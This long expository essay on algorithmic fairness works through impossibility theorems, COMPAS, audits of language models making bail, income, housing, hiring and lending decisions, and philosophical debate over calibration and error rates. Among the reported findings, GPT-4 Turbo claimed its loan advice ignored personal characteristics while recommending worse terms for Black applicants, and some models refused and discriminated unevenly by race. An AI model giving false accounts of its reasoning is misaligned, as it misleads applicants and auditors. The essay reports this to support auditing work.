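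More data of the same kind can bring a model closer to the best possible predictor, but lowering the floor takes new information about the people. It also matters whom the information is about. Suppose a new source made predictions for B perfect and left those for A unchanged. With scores calibrated in each group, the budget would fall from 0.051 to 0.035, yet both gaps would widen. Negatives would average 0.42 in A and 0 in B, so their gap would grow from 0.30 to 0.42. Positives would average 0.58 in A and 1 in B, so their gap would grow from 0.07 to 0.42. The total falls only because the second gap now has the opposite sign.

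Elzayn and Goldin describe accuracy and fairness as complements, which is true of the net total but not of every gap a defendant or borrower might experience. As long as base rates differ, any mean squared error above zero makes the budget positive, so at least one gap remains until predictions are perfect for both groups.

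## What do language models do when they make such decisions?

Experiments on language models can show which fairness criteria a particular model violates, and whether it violates them by more than the base rates and its accuracy require. Such experiments cannot test the impossibility theorems themselves, because the theorems are arithmetic.

### Predicting rearrest

*Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) tested three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral NeMo, on 1,000 of the Broward County defendants. Each model read a short description of the defendant's age, sex, charge and criminal record, sometimes with race, and predicted, yes or no, whether the person would commit another crime within two years. An earlier study had asked people recruited online the same question, 20 for each defendant, so the models could be compared with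 the majority answer of lay people as well as with COMPAS.

The models were no more accurate than the lay people. On average, their accuracy was within two percentage points of COMPAS's, although as far as the researchers knew, nobody had trained them for the task. Their answers matched the lay majority's 83 to 87 percent of the time and COMPAS's 60 to 67 percent of the time. Mallari and colleagues concluded that the models decide much as humans do. But the models and the lay people read the same short description, while COMPAS used a long questionnaire, so shared information may explain some of the agreement.

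All three models predicted too many rearrests, whereas the lay people and COMPAS predicted about the right number. The excess was largest for Hispanic defendants, followed by white and then Black defendants. But the models predicted rearrest for Black defendants almost 50 percent more often than for either other group. They therefore look harshest on Hispanic defendants if we compare predicted rearrests with actual ones, and harshest on Black defendants if we compare the share of each group predicted to be rearrested.

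Mallari and colleagues did not report false positive and false negative rates by race, but the measures they plotted are enough to calculate them. False positives plus false negatives equal total wrong decisions, and false positives minus false negatives equal the number of people flagged minus the number of actual positives. Suppose a group has a base rate of 50 percent, and a model flags 60 percent of the group and classifies 65 percent of the group correctly. The two sums are then 35 percent and 10 percent of the group, so false positives are 22.5 percent of the group and false negatives are 12.5 percent. The false positive rate is therefore 45 percent, the false negative rate is 25 percent, and 62.5 percent of flags are correct.

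In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured error rates by race directly. They turned COMPAS records into text and asked GPT-4o-mini for predictions, which were right 64 percent of the time. One error rate differed between the racial groups by 78 percentage points, and the other by 47. (They report one gap and the average of the two, and the other gap is calculated from these.) Conventional models trained on the same data, without any fairness correction, were right 65 percent of the time and had gaps of 24 and 28 points. Since both kinds of model were about equally accurate on the same population, the theorems cannot explain most of the language model's gap.

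Li and colleagues found that putting 16 solved cases in the prompt could shrink the gaps. One method of choosing the cases cut the 78-point gap to 19 points, but it also made the predictions much less informative. The share of people classified correctly, averaged over the two outcome classes, fell from 66 percent to 57 percent, and random answers would score 50.

### Asking for a probability

Whether a language model's scores are calibrated can depend on how someone asks for them. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) tested 17 models on US census data. In the main task, a model read ten facts about a person and estimated the chance that the person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers either posed a multiple-choice question and read off the probabilities that the model assigned to the answers "A" and "B", or asked the model to write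 down a probability.

To measure calibration, they sorted people into ten bands by score and compared each band's average score with its share of high earners. With multiple-choice questions, the models' average difference ranged from 0.14 to 0.63, compared with 0.03 for a simple regression. Most of the models still ranked people by income better than the regression did.

Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, generally made multiple-choice calibration worse. Untuned models' scores clustered around 0.5 even when a person's income was fairly predictable, while tuned models' scores clustered near 0 and 1 even when it wasn't. Tuning left Llama 3 70B's ability to rank people unchanged but raised its calibration error from 0.20 to 0.27. Asking for a written probability improved calibration in most of the tuned models, lowering GPT-4o mini's error from 0.24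 to 0.05.

A model can be well calibrated overall but miscalibrated within groups. In the worst cases that Cruz and colleagues found, the tuned versions of Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B scored Black people 0.17 and 0.13 lower, on average, than Asian people with the same actual chance of a high income. This miscalibration did not improve balance between the groups. Asian Americans are more likely than Black Americans to earn over $50,000, so even calibrated scores would tend to favor them, and these models widened the gap. Most other models showed no such striking difference, and some untuned models erred in the opposite direction.

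Newer models can be much better calibrated, at least on other subjects. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 estimated success rates on cybersecurity tasks with average errors of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. This is encouraging for their general ability to express uncertainty, but it does not show whether a score of 0.3 means the same thing for two groups of people.

### Newer models and real outcomes

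Few audits of recent models compare their decisions with what happened to real people. Li and colleagues did so for GPT-5 and three other models, using census records on income. Without solved cases in the prompt, GPT-5 classified 83 percent of people correctly. Among those who earned more than $50,000, the share it correctly identified differed by 32 percentage points between men and women. Among those who earned less, the share it wrongly labeled as high earners differed by 14 points. Uncorrected conventional models classified 85 percent of people correctly, with gaps of 10 and 8 points.

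Earlier studies had found smaller gaps, often because they used test sets with equal numbers of people from each group and with each outcome. When Li and colleagues switched from such a balanced test set to a random sample, the gap in favorable predictions more than doubled on average.

Balancing a test set this way also makes the base rates equal, which removes the conflict the test should detect. In the running example, with error rates of 30 percent in both groups, flags are correct far less often in B than in A. On a balanced test set, they would be correct 70 percent of the time in both.

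Li and colleagues found a 50 percent larger gap in true positive rates on the random samples than on the balanced ones, even though balancing changes only the number of positives and negatives and so should not affect error rates. Some of this difference is probably noise. A random sample of 512 people contains few high-earning women, and gaps measured on small groups tend to be too large when researchers ignore their direction.

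Small numbers are a bigger problem in *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou, 2026). The study, conducted with a nonprofit that helps people living on the streets, used records of 471 clients to predict who would reach shelter, permanent housing or some other placement by 2021. Llama models without task-specific training were right 23 to 33 percent of the time. Training a 70-billion-parameter version on past placements raised accuracy to 70 percent, compared with 61 percent for a conventional model.

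That training also increased the disparities. For each kind of placement, Lee and colleagues compared a group's true positive rate with the rate for everyone. The average difference was 7 points. It fell to 2, with almost no loss of accuracy, when they also gave the trained model summaries of outreach workers' notes. When they then told the model which past fact was most predictive, the largest difference rose from 10 points to 47.

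These swings may be largely due to chance. Lee and colleagues set aside 15 percent of the records for testing, or about 70 people, and men outnumbered women by about four to one. With roughly 14 women spread over four outcomes, one woman could move a true positive rate by 20 points or more. The outcome itself is also a problem, because a prediction counts as correct if it matches the placement that housing agencies and landlords actually made, and Lee and colleagues point to a long history of racial discrimination in such decisions.

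A small gap between groups can also be meaningless. The loan-approval tests in *Accept or Deny?* (2025) included two baselines that gave every applicant the same answer. Both had zero gap in approval rates and in true positive rates, because they ignored all the evidence and so treated both groups alike.

Most of these audits leave out the criterion Northpointe used. They report gaps in error rates or in the share of people who get a favorable decision, which *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) calls a standard choice for auditing language models. Apart from Cruz and colleagues' work, there is little evidence on whether a model's positive answers are equally reliable across groups.

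### Changing only the name

Process-level tests can be run without outcome data. For language models, researchers often use a swap test, which changes only a person's name or stated race.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* They built 24,024 pairs of applications for real entry-level jobs. Both applications in a pair had the same education and work history, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. The models answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether the applicant should get a phone screen. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, said yes to white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often. The 13 later models either showed no significant gap or favored Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points. Most of the later models tested for gender bias also favored women.

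Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to align models may have reversed the bias. The reversal is plausible, but their evidence for a pattern before 2024 comes from a single model.

The average gap also leaves out many changed decisions, because differences in opposite directions cancel out. Llama 3.1 8B gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15 percent of the total. Its 3.01-point gap implies that it favored the applicant with the Black-sounding name in about 2,180 of those pairs and the one with the white-sounding name in about 1,460. Many of a model's decisions could depend on an applicant's name even if its average gap were zero.

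*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026) tested 20 models by having them choose between two people with different documents, then choose again with the gender or ethnicity labels swapped. When the choice brought a benefit, such as a promotion or a loan, the models picked the woman 56.4 percent of the time. When it brought a harm, such as a layoff, they picked the man 51.3 percent of the time. Differences by ethnicity were extremely small. The order of the candidates mattered more than any of these labels. In the gender tests involving a benefit, the models picked the first-listed person 57.2 percent of the time.

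Medical judgments look similar. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) tested 24 model configurations on 50 cases written by clinicians and found no racial or sex difference that remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In a smaller test with four models, one apparent pattern came from a single name, which is a good reason to use several names for each group.

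Lending is the exception. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) varied the applicant's stated race and credit score in real mortgage applications. Its main model, GPT-4 Turbo, recommended approval less often for Black applicants than for white applicants. The gap was 8.5 percentage points for applicants with average credit scores and 13.3 for those with low scores. Black applicants needed credit scores about 52 points higher to get the same approval rate as white applicants. Eight models from three developers showed similar patterns.

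### Why passing a swap test is not enough

Suppose a model flags everyone with a recent arrest and ignores race completely. It passes every swap test. Here are its results in two counties, each with the same base rates as groups A and B:

| | Group A, both counties | Group B, first county | Group B, second county |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives with a recent arrest | 350 of 500 | 140 of 200 | 140 of 200 |
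| Negatives with a recent arrest | 150 of 500 | 60 of 800 | 240 of 800 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% | 30% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 70% | 70% | 37% |

In the first county the model passes Northpointe's test and fails ProPublica's, and in the second it does the opposite, even though the model and its swap-test result are the same in both. A swap test measures how a model responds to a label, while calibration and error rates also depend on how the rest of the evidence is distributed among the people it judges.

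Failing a swap test does not settle whether a model is fair either. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) describes a college that relies on letters from teachers who underrate students of one race. An algorithm that knows an applicant's race can learn that those students do better than their letters suggest and adjust its predictions. Its predictions would change if someone swapped the race on a file, but they would be more accurate because the algorithm uses race.

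Unlike most studies, Bowen and colleagues added real outcomes to a swap test. In a separate set of loans, Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments at similar rates. When the model was not given a borrower's race, its recommended interest rates showed no racial gap after adjusting for credit risk. Adding race led it to recommend substantially higher rates for Black borrowers, which made its recommendations less fair without any apparent gain in predicting who would repay. The repayment comparison covers only people whom lenders had approved.

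### Telling a model not to discriminate

Bowen and colleagues found that instructing the model to "use no bias" eliminated the racial gap in approvals and cut the gap in interest rates from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points.

Mallari and colleagues tried a much longer instruction on the COMPAS cases. They told the model that considering race, gender or age would be illegal, and asked it to decide as if those details had been removed. GPT-4o's accuracy mostly rose or stayed the same. Mistral NeMo became more accurate for white defendants and less accurate for Black defendants. Llama 3.2 stopped flagging most of the people it had flagged before, and its accuracy fell in almost every setting. Refusals to answer also increased, and high refusal rates were more common for Black and Hispanic defendants than for white ones.

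An instruction about race can change a different trade-off. With Llama, it shifted the balance of errors from false positives to missed positives, which nobody had asked for. In Hall and colleagues' experiments, telling a model to avoid biased reasoning narrowed some gaps in error rates but greatly reduced accuracy.

A language model that perfectly followed an instruction to ignore race would still not produce equal error rates. It would behave as in the two-county example, where the error rates depended on who had a recent arrest.

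### Who chose the criterion?

In the COMPAS dispute, Northpointe could name the fairness criterion its software was meant to satisfy. Someone who asks a language model whether to release a defendant usually names no criterion, and the model's developer is unlikely to have chosen one for bail decisions. The model's decisions will still satisfy some criteria better than others.

A language model's balance between false positives and missed positives comes from choices people made for other reasons. Cruz and colleagues changed a model's calibration by asking for a number instead of a letter. When Mallari and colleagues added the defendant's COMPAS score to the prompt, the models went from predicting too many rearrests to predicting too few. Whoever wrote such a prompt would have shifted that balance, perhaps without knowing it.

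The model cannot correct for this while it decides one case at a time. A false positive rate is measured across many people and depends on outcomes that have not happened yet. A single case file contains neither the model's earlier decisions nor their results. A developer could supply a running tally, but someone would still have to choose which rate to equalize.

For the same reason, a model's explanations do not reveal the criterion. "Three prior convictions suggest a high risk" might be a sensible reason in every case even if the procedure flags four times as many negatives in one group as in the other. Explanations can also be wrong about the individual case. When Bowen and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on loan applications, it wrote that its responses did not take into account "any personal characteristics of individuals", and then recommended worse terms for Black applicants.

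### Recovering the trade-off

An auditor can still work out what trade-off a model makes. The simplest method is to run the model on many past cases with known outcomes, fill in the eight counts and calculate the rates for each group.

We can also estimate how much weight a model's decisions give to false positives relative to missed positives. Suppose a decision-maker flags everyone whose risk is above a cutoff *c*. Flagging and not flagging must be equally bad at the cutoff, so the decision-maker is treating a false positive as *c*/(1 − *c*) times as bad as a missed positive. The two mistakes count equally at a cutoff of 0.5, and at 0.3 a false positive counts 43 percent as much as a missed positive.

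In the simulation in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, equalizing the two groups' false positive rates at about 27 percent requires a cutoff of 0.30 in the group with the lower base rate and 0.50 in the other. Relative to a missed positive, wrongly flagging someone in the group with the lower base rate therefore counts less than half as much as wrongly flagging someone in the other group. Someone who favored equal false positive rates because they protect innocent people might not expect this.

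Language models often give only a yes or no, so the auditor has to estimate the cutoffs. One way is to build a separate risk score from past outcomes, calibrated in each group, and find the score at which the model's answers switch from mostly no to mostly yes. The average accuracy of the flags is not enough to determine a cutoff, because flags that are right 70 percent of the time could include many obvious cases or none. The estimate will be wrong if the model uses information in the files that the auditor's score misses.

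Both methods need data that many institutions lack. The auditor has to know each person's group, even if the model may not use that information. US mortgage lenders, for example, collect data on race for later analysis but may not use it in their decisions. The auditor also has to estimate outcomes for people who were previously detained or rejected.

An auditor also needs enough cases to measure error rates precisely. Measuring a 30 percent error rate to within 5 points, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 320 people with the relevant outcome. In group B, where one person in five is a positive, an auditor would need about 1,600 people to measure the false negative rate that precisely. The housing study's test set had about 70 people across all groups.

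### Are models easier to examine than people?

Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, who both worked on the 2016 theorem, argue with two colleagues that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect than it is in human decisions. A manager accused of discrimination may lie, or may not know why one applicant seemed better than another. The manager also can't decide again with only the applicant's race changed and no memory of the first decision.

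With an algorithm, an investigator can do that, and can also see what outcome the developers told it to predict, what data they gave it, and how much pursuing one goal would set back another. The researchers found, for example, that an algorithm could in principle allow New York to jail 42 percent fewer people before trial with no increase in crime. Officials who have such figures must decide openly which trade-off they want.

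These benefits depend on regulation. Kleinberg and colleagues say developers would have to store the training data and make it available for examination, and they warn that unregulated algorithms could make discrimination even harder to detect. Their argument covers only algorithms trained on past cases to predict a chosen outcome, and they note that other kinds would need a separate analysis.

Part of the argument carries over to language models, which are in one respect far easier to examine than judges. Every swap test in this section gives a model the same case twice, and Gao and colleagues could collect hundreds of thousands of hiring decisions without involving any employers.

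The part about objectives applies less well to language models. A developer who trains a model to predict rearrest has specified what counts as a mistake. A general-purpose language model is trained to continue text and then to give answers that people prefer, so it has no stated target for bail decisions that an investigator could criticize. Its training data are also too broad, and usually too secret, for anyone to trace a gap in mortgage approvals to a particular source. If the model answers only yes or no, officials have no cutoff they can move to see the effects of a different trade-off. To get one, they would have to ask for probabilities and check that these are calibrated.

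It is also less clear what the investigator should examine, because the decisions come from a model together with its prompt and settings, and small changes to any of these can affect them. In Rozado's tests, the order of two candidates affected the choice. Mallari and colleagues found that a blank placeholder photo changed predictions of rearrest about as much as a real one, although they had also added an instruction telling the model it was a judge, which may have contributed. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* recommends a separate audit for each configuration in use.

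Training a language model on past outcomes, as Lee and colleagues did with housing placements, provides some of the missing information, because the target and the training examples are on record. Without such training, an institution can still record the exact prompt, model version and answer for each case, and add the outcome when it becomes known. Those records would be enough to fill in the eight counts, though they would not explain the model's decisions.

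## Does fairness require both criteria?

The theorems prove that an imperfect procedure must fail either calibration or equal error rates when base rates differ. Concluding that the procedure must be unfair also takes the moral premise that fairness requires both criteria, and several philosophers reject that premise.

If fairness requires only one of the two criteria, the impossibility theorems still apply to every procedure, but failing the other criterion would not in itself be unfair. Most criticism of the criteria has focused on equal error rates, and much of it draws on a thought experiment about coins.

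### Hedden's coins

Hedden finds a clearly fair procedure and checks which criteria it fails. If a perfectly fair procedure can fail a criterion, fairness does not require that criterion.

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* gives an example in which each person receives a coin at random and goes at random to one of two rooms. The coins are biased, and each is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The predictor reports the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It ignores the room, and no other method can be expected to predict as well.

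The first room has 12 people with coins labeled 0.75 and 8 with coins labeled 0.125. The second has 10 people with coins labeled 0.6 and 10 with coins labeled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest, and heads counts as the positive outcome, these are the results:

| | First room | Second room |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads, landed heads | 9 | 6 |
| Predicted heads, landed tails | 3 | 4 |
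| Predicted tails, landed heads | 1 | 4 |
| Predicted tails, landed tails | 7 | 6 |
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The base rates are equal, so the impossibility theorems do not force these gaps. The error rates differ because the second room's coins are harder to predict. Elzayn and Goldin's budget is zero here, and the gaps in average scores cancel out. People whose coins land heads have an average score of 0.69 in the first room and 0.52 in the second, while people whose coins land tails average 0.31 and 0.48.

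Hedden considers eleven outcome-level criteria. This predictor fails ten of them, including predictive parity, and satisfies only calibration within groups, which it would satisfy however people were divided between the rooms. He concludes that fairness requires none of the ten and "perhaps" requires calibration. He also thinks the predictor is perfectly fair, so in his view failing the ten criteria is not even a minor unfairness outweighed by some benefit.

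Equalizing the error rates would mean making the predictor worse on purpose. Nobody can predict the second room's coins any better, so the least harmful way is to add mistakes in the first room until both error rates there reach 40 percent. That doubles the wrong predictions in the first room, from 4 to 8, without helping anyone in the second.

Random assignment would almost never produce rooms like these. The chance of sending exactly these 20 people to the first room is about 1 in 138 billion. Hedden needs only one possible case, so this does not weaken his argument. But because chance so rarely produces such a split, a large gap between real groups usually has a cause, and with race the cause may be a history of injustice. Hedden accepts that rooms differ from races in this respect, so he adds a version in which a calibrated algorithm predicts something like reoffending from people's real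 characteristics, and the people then go to rooms at random. Those characteristics may reflect past injustice, but the algorithm still isn't unfair to anyone because of their room.

A defender of equal error rates could say that fairness requires them only between groups with a history of unequal treatment. The coin example does not refute this narrower claim, because it is clearly fair only if it leaves that history out. But the defender must then explain why equal error rates are the right remedy. Hedden would often prefer other remedies, such as reparations or criminal justice reform. He compares this to a congestion charge that costs poorer drivers a larger share of their income. A city can keep the charge to reduce traffic and address the inequality by cutting income tax for low earners.

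### People far from the cutoff

The coins are one example of a more general problem with error rates, which depend heavily on people whose risk is far from the cutoff. Hedden credits the argument to Ian Ayres and to Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel. On their view, a fair procedure treats borderline cases alike, so the least risky person it flags should be equally risky in every group.

Suppose a court detains everyone whose chance of a new arrest is at least 0.5, and that it knows these chances exactly:

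| | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants with a risk of 0.6, all detained | 100 | 100 |
| Defendants with a risk of 0.1, all released | 100 | 400 |
| False positive rate | 31% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 14% | 40% |

Every defendant would have been treated the same way in the other town. The false positive rate is three times as high in the first town only because the second has more low-risk defendants. The police in the first town could lower the false positive rate there by arresting more people who pose almost no risk.

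The argument against ProPublica's test counts equally against Northpointe's test for yes-or-no decisions, predictive parity, which depends on how far above the cutoff the flagged people are.

In practice, an auditor does not know anyone's true risk, so a gap in error rates that comes from many easy cases can look just like one that comes from a stricter cutoff for one group. Hedden concedes that people will always disagree about which real cases are borderline, because they disagree about which facts a decision should consider. His argument shows that error rates can differ without unfairness, but it does not establish that this is true in any particular court.

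### Long's grader

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, asks whether anyone could reasonably complain about unequal false positive rates. In his main example, the decision-maker is human: a teacher grading papers from two sections of a course. In the first section, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In the second, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in the first section and 20 in the second, and in both sections 80 percent of the Bs are correct. So 2 of the 20 A papers in the first section (10 percent) wrongly get a B, compared with 4 of the 10 in the second (40 percent).

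Filbert, a student in the second section, wrote an A paper and got a B. He complains that his section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long answers that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in the other section, because a B there was just as likely to be wrong. Long argues that Filbert therefore can't complain that the grading was unfair to his section. If the teacher had graded the first section slightly more harshly, so that 25 percent of its Bs were wrong, Filbert should prefer his own section, even though the first section's false positive rate would be only 15 percent.

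But Filbert is asking how likely an A paper was to get a B, and Long answers with how likely a B was to be wrong. Whether Filbert's section mattered depends on how easy the A papers were to recognize in each section and how carefully the teacher read them, which the numbers don't show. The teacher catches 80 percent of the B papers in each section. If the A papers were equally easy to recognize and read equally carefully in both sections, the false positive rates would be equal too, and about 94 percent of the second section's Bs would be correct.

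The second section's A papers may look more like B papers, or the teacher may have read them less carefully. In the first case, Filbert's paper would have received the same grade in either section, and Long is right. In the second, Filbert has a good reason to prefer the other section, even though a B is equally reliable in both. Long could reply that the complaint is then about carelessness, since Long accepts that a calibrated procedure can be unfair if it is needlessly inaccurate. That seems correct, but the unequal error rates would still be a useful sign of the carelessness.

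Long's second argument is that equalizing false positive rates can have absurd results. When scores are calibrated and base rates differ, it requires a different cutoff for each group. Suppose a program gives cash to people at high risk of a new arrest. To equalize false positive rates, the program would have to set a higher cutoff for Black defendants, so some of them would get nothing while white defendants with the same risk received money.

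This is a good reason not to equalize false positive rates everywhere. It is weaker against someone who wants equal rates of *harmful* mistakes, because giving someone money by mistake does not harm them. The harmful mistake here is missing someone who needed help, and COMPAS missed white defendants more often than Black defendants. Helping more white defendants is a less absurd recommendation, although it would still favor some of them over Black defendants with the same risk.

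Long also tries to explain why equal error rates seem fair. Suppose 150 people are known to be short enough for a caving trip, but 30 of them have to stay behind. A fair lottery gives each of the 150 the same chance of missing the trip, whether they are men or women. A court cannot hold such a lottery among defendants who would stay out of trouble, because it does not know who they are. It can only decide how much risk to accept from each person.

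Long allows that false positive rates can matter indirectly, because needlessly detaining a large share of a community might do more damage than the sum of the individual detentions. But the rate is only a rough guide to that damage. In the two-town example, the court needlessly detains 40 people in each town, although the rates are 31 and 10 percent.

### Predictions from other people's records

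Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object that Hedden's example leaves out the main reason to worry about predictions of human behavior. We can learn a coin's chance of heads by tossing it many times, but we can't repeatedly release the same defendant to learn their chance of arrest, so COMPAS has to rely on the records of other defendants.

Viganò and colleagues consider this morally different because people may have a right to be treated as individuals. A driver might accept a higher insurance premium based on her own accidents but object to one based on the accidents of other people her age. They do not think this right is absolute, since an emergency doctor may rely on statistics about other patients to save a life. But they think using other people's records needs a justification, part of which might be that mistakes harm different groups in proportion.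 Equal error rates could ensure this. They conclude only that Hedden has not ruled it out.

Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, answers by changing the source of the labels. In this version, coins from the same factory run all have the same bias, and each label comes from past tosses of other coins in the run. The prediction now depends on other coins' records, but it seems as fair as before. Viganò and colleagues could reply that coins have no right to be treated as individuals. Hedden's version about reoffending is harder for them to answer, because its algorithm can learn from other people's records and still seems fair to both rooms.

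Equalizing error rates, the criterion they want to keep, also would not protect the right they describe. If relying on other people's records wrongs a defendant, the adjusted procedure still does so, because it relies on the same records. The right may not even rule out predictions based on those records. As Viganò and colleagues report, the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen takes treating people as individuals to mean judging them accurately, using all the relevant information that is reasonably available. A judge or a language model that read a defendant's whole file could do this while drawing on the outcomes of thousands of other cases.

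### Belief and action

Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that calibration and equal error rates are not rival accounts of fairness. Calibration is about what a judge should believe about a defendant with a given score. Fairness usually concerns what people do, and she thinks error rates are more relevant to that.

Hellman proposes comparing each group's ratio of false positive rate to false negative rate, but does not conclude that fairness requires equal error rates. She treats a difference between groups' ratios as a reason to suspect biased data or a procedure that compounds an earlier injustice. On ProPublica's counts, the ratio was 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants.

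The ratio depends partly on people far from the cutoff, so it is a less direct measure of how a procedure weighs each kind of mistake than it seems. In the two towns it is 2.2 and 0.25, although the court uses the same cutoff in both and so weighs the mistakes the same way. A difference in the ratio may be worth investigating, as Hellman says, but there may be nothing wrong.

Calibration is still relevant to fairness despite the distinction between belief and action, because judges act on what they believe. In Long's example, a score of 8 means an 80 percent chance of a new arrest for white defendants and a 60 percent chance for Black defendants. A judge who does not know this detains everyone with an 8. The chance that a detention is unnecessary is then 20 percent for a white defendant with that score and 40 percent for a Black defendant. The effect is the same as openly using a lower cutoff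 for Black defendants. Long concludes that fairness requires calibration once a court has chosen the right cutoffs. Those cutoffs may differ if detention does more harm to one group, but that reason is unrelated to base rates.

Hellman's preferred remedy is to make predictions more accurate. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* suggests letting an algorithm use race to determine how it weighs other facts. Unstable housing, for example, might predict a new arrest for white defendants but not for Black defendants. Better predictions would reduce the conflict but wouldn't settle which criterion matters.

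### Does fairness require calibration?

Loi and Heitz (2021), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that fairness requires calibration in some contexts but not in others. They use Lippert-Rasmussen's definition of discrimination, which is roughly treating people worse because they belong to a socially important group, through a kind of act that leaves members of that group worse off than others.

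In their first case, Ann and Bob use an app that estimates the chance that they will enjoy a film. A film they enjoy is worth 1, a film they dislike is worth −1, and not watching is worth 0, so both watch any film with a score above 0.5. If every chance from 0 to 1 is equally common and Ann's scores are accurate, she gains an average of 0.25 per recommendation. If Bob's scores are too high, leading him to watch every film with a true chance above 0.3, he gains only 0.21. If the app does this to men in general, it discriminates against them.

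Equal error rates would not prevent this. Men and women might watch the same number of films they should have skipped, but the men's films might each have a 10 percent chance of pleasing them and the women's a 40 percent chance. The average loss from such a film would be 0.8 for men and 0.2 for women.

Loi and Heitz's second case is a judge who uses different cutoffs for men and women to equalize their error rates, which makes the label "high risk" less reliable for one sex. Loi and Heitz count one unit of harm whenever someone who would not have reoffended stays in prison, and no harm otherwise. They conclude that men and women suffer the same average harm, so the judge does not discriminate.

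That is true only among people who would not have reoffended. In the running example, with a false positive rate of 30 percent in both groups, the judge needlessly detains 150 of every thousand people in A and 240 of every thousand in B. B is therefore worse off by Loi and Heitz's own measure. To equalize the average harm, the judge would need to lower the false positive rate in B to 18.75 percent. If the false negative rates stayed at 30 percent, flags would be correct 70 percent of the time in A and 48 percent in B. The corrected example would violate both calibration and equal error rates but still pass their test for discrimination. It therefore supports their claim that a fair procedure can violate calibration, but it does not support requiring equal error rates.

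Hedden's coin example also counts against calibration as a requirement of fairness. A predictor that reported only "heads" or "tails", and not the number on the label, would be just as fair, but "heads" would be right 75 percent of the time in the first room and 60 percent in the second. If we treat its answers as a score with two values, they are not calibrated. Hedden could reply that calibration applies only to numbers offered as probabilities. But then it would not apply to a language model that answers only yes or no, or to an interviewer who calls some candidates "promising". The interviewer would not be unfair just because 75 percent of the promising candidates from one university did well and only 60 percent of those from another.

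Fleisher has a similar counterexample. A city assigns every house the highest score for lead risk, because removing lead paint is cheap and missing it could poison children. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead paint, so the same score corresponds to different probabilities of lead paint for different groups, yet nobody has a reasonable complaint. Here too, a defender of calibration can say that the score is a recommendation rather than a probability. The requirement that remains after both cases is fairly narrow: someone who reports a probability should not report one that is wrong for a particular group.

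Even calibration can conflict with a criterion about how predictions are made, such as ignoring group membership. Hedden imagines unlabeled coins that all have a 0.1 chance of heads in one room and a 0.3 chance in the other. Scores can be calibrated within each room only if they depend on which room a coin is in. If fairness cannot require both criteria, Hedden would rather give up the requirement to ignore group membership.

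Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes the usual reason for requiring calibration, that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for everyone. In her example, a score of 8 corresponds to an 80 percent chance of the outcome for Black people and for white people, and also for 20-year-olds and for 35-year-olds, but to a 92.5 percent chance for men and 67.5 percent for women. Emily is a white 20-year-old woman with a score of 8. Her chance is 80 percent if we go by her race or age, 67.5 percent if we go by her sex, and 70 percent if we go by all three together.

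A person belongs to many groups with different base rates, and calibration by race does not show which rate applies to her. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group. Hu adds that thought experiments tend to hide the problem because the people in them are grouped only by room or course section.

Hu's argument undermines the claim that calibration by race guarantees each individual a score with the same meaning. Calibration by race can still be useful, and she leaves open that it could have some other justification. If a score exaggerates the risk of Black defendants as a group, a court with a single cutoff will detain some defendants it would have released if their scores had been accurate. But choosing to check calibration by race, rather than by some arbitrary grouping, then rests on a moral judgment about which groups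 matter. Equal error rates require the same judgment, since rates that are equal for two races may still differ between men and women.

### The criteria as evidence

Fleisher concludes from such counterexamples that fairness requires none of these criteria. Meeting or failing one can still be evidence about whether a procedure is fair. Similarly, fingerprints on a murder weapon are evidence against a suspect, even though murderers sometimes wear gloves and innocent people sometimes own the weapon. The strength of the evidence from a gap in error rates depends on how likely that gap would be if the procedure were fair.

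The impossibility theorems help in interpreting gaps in error rates. When base rates differ, even a fair procedure is likely to have unequal error rates, so the existence of a gap is weak evidence of unfairness, though its size can be more informative. Base rates account for much of COMPAS's gap in false positive rates, but they cannot account for most of GPT-4o-mini's gap in Li and colleagues' experiment, which was far larger than the gaps of conventional models with about the same accuracy. GPT-4o-mini's gap is therefore much stronger evidence of a problem in the procedure itself.

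Fleisher takes a harsher view of COMPAS, arguing that the gap in false positive rates can outweigh the evidence from calibration because the harm falls on people who go to jail unnecessarily. Fleisher adds that in a just society the base rates would be equal and a fair score could meet both criteria. But the harsher verdict on the software is hard to reconcile with the evidence account, because a large gap was likely whether or not the software was fair. The gap may point to injustice in policing or economic opportunity, but the difference in base rates already points to that, and an auditor can read the base rates directly from the records.

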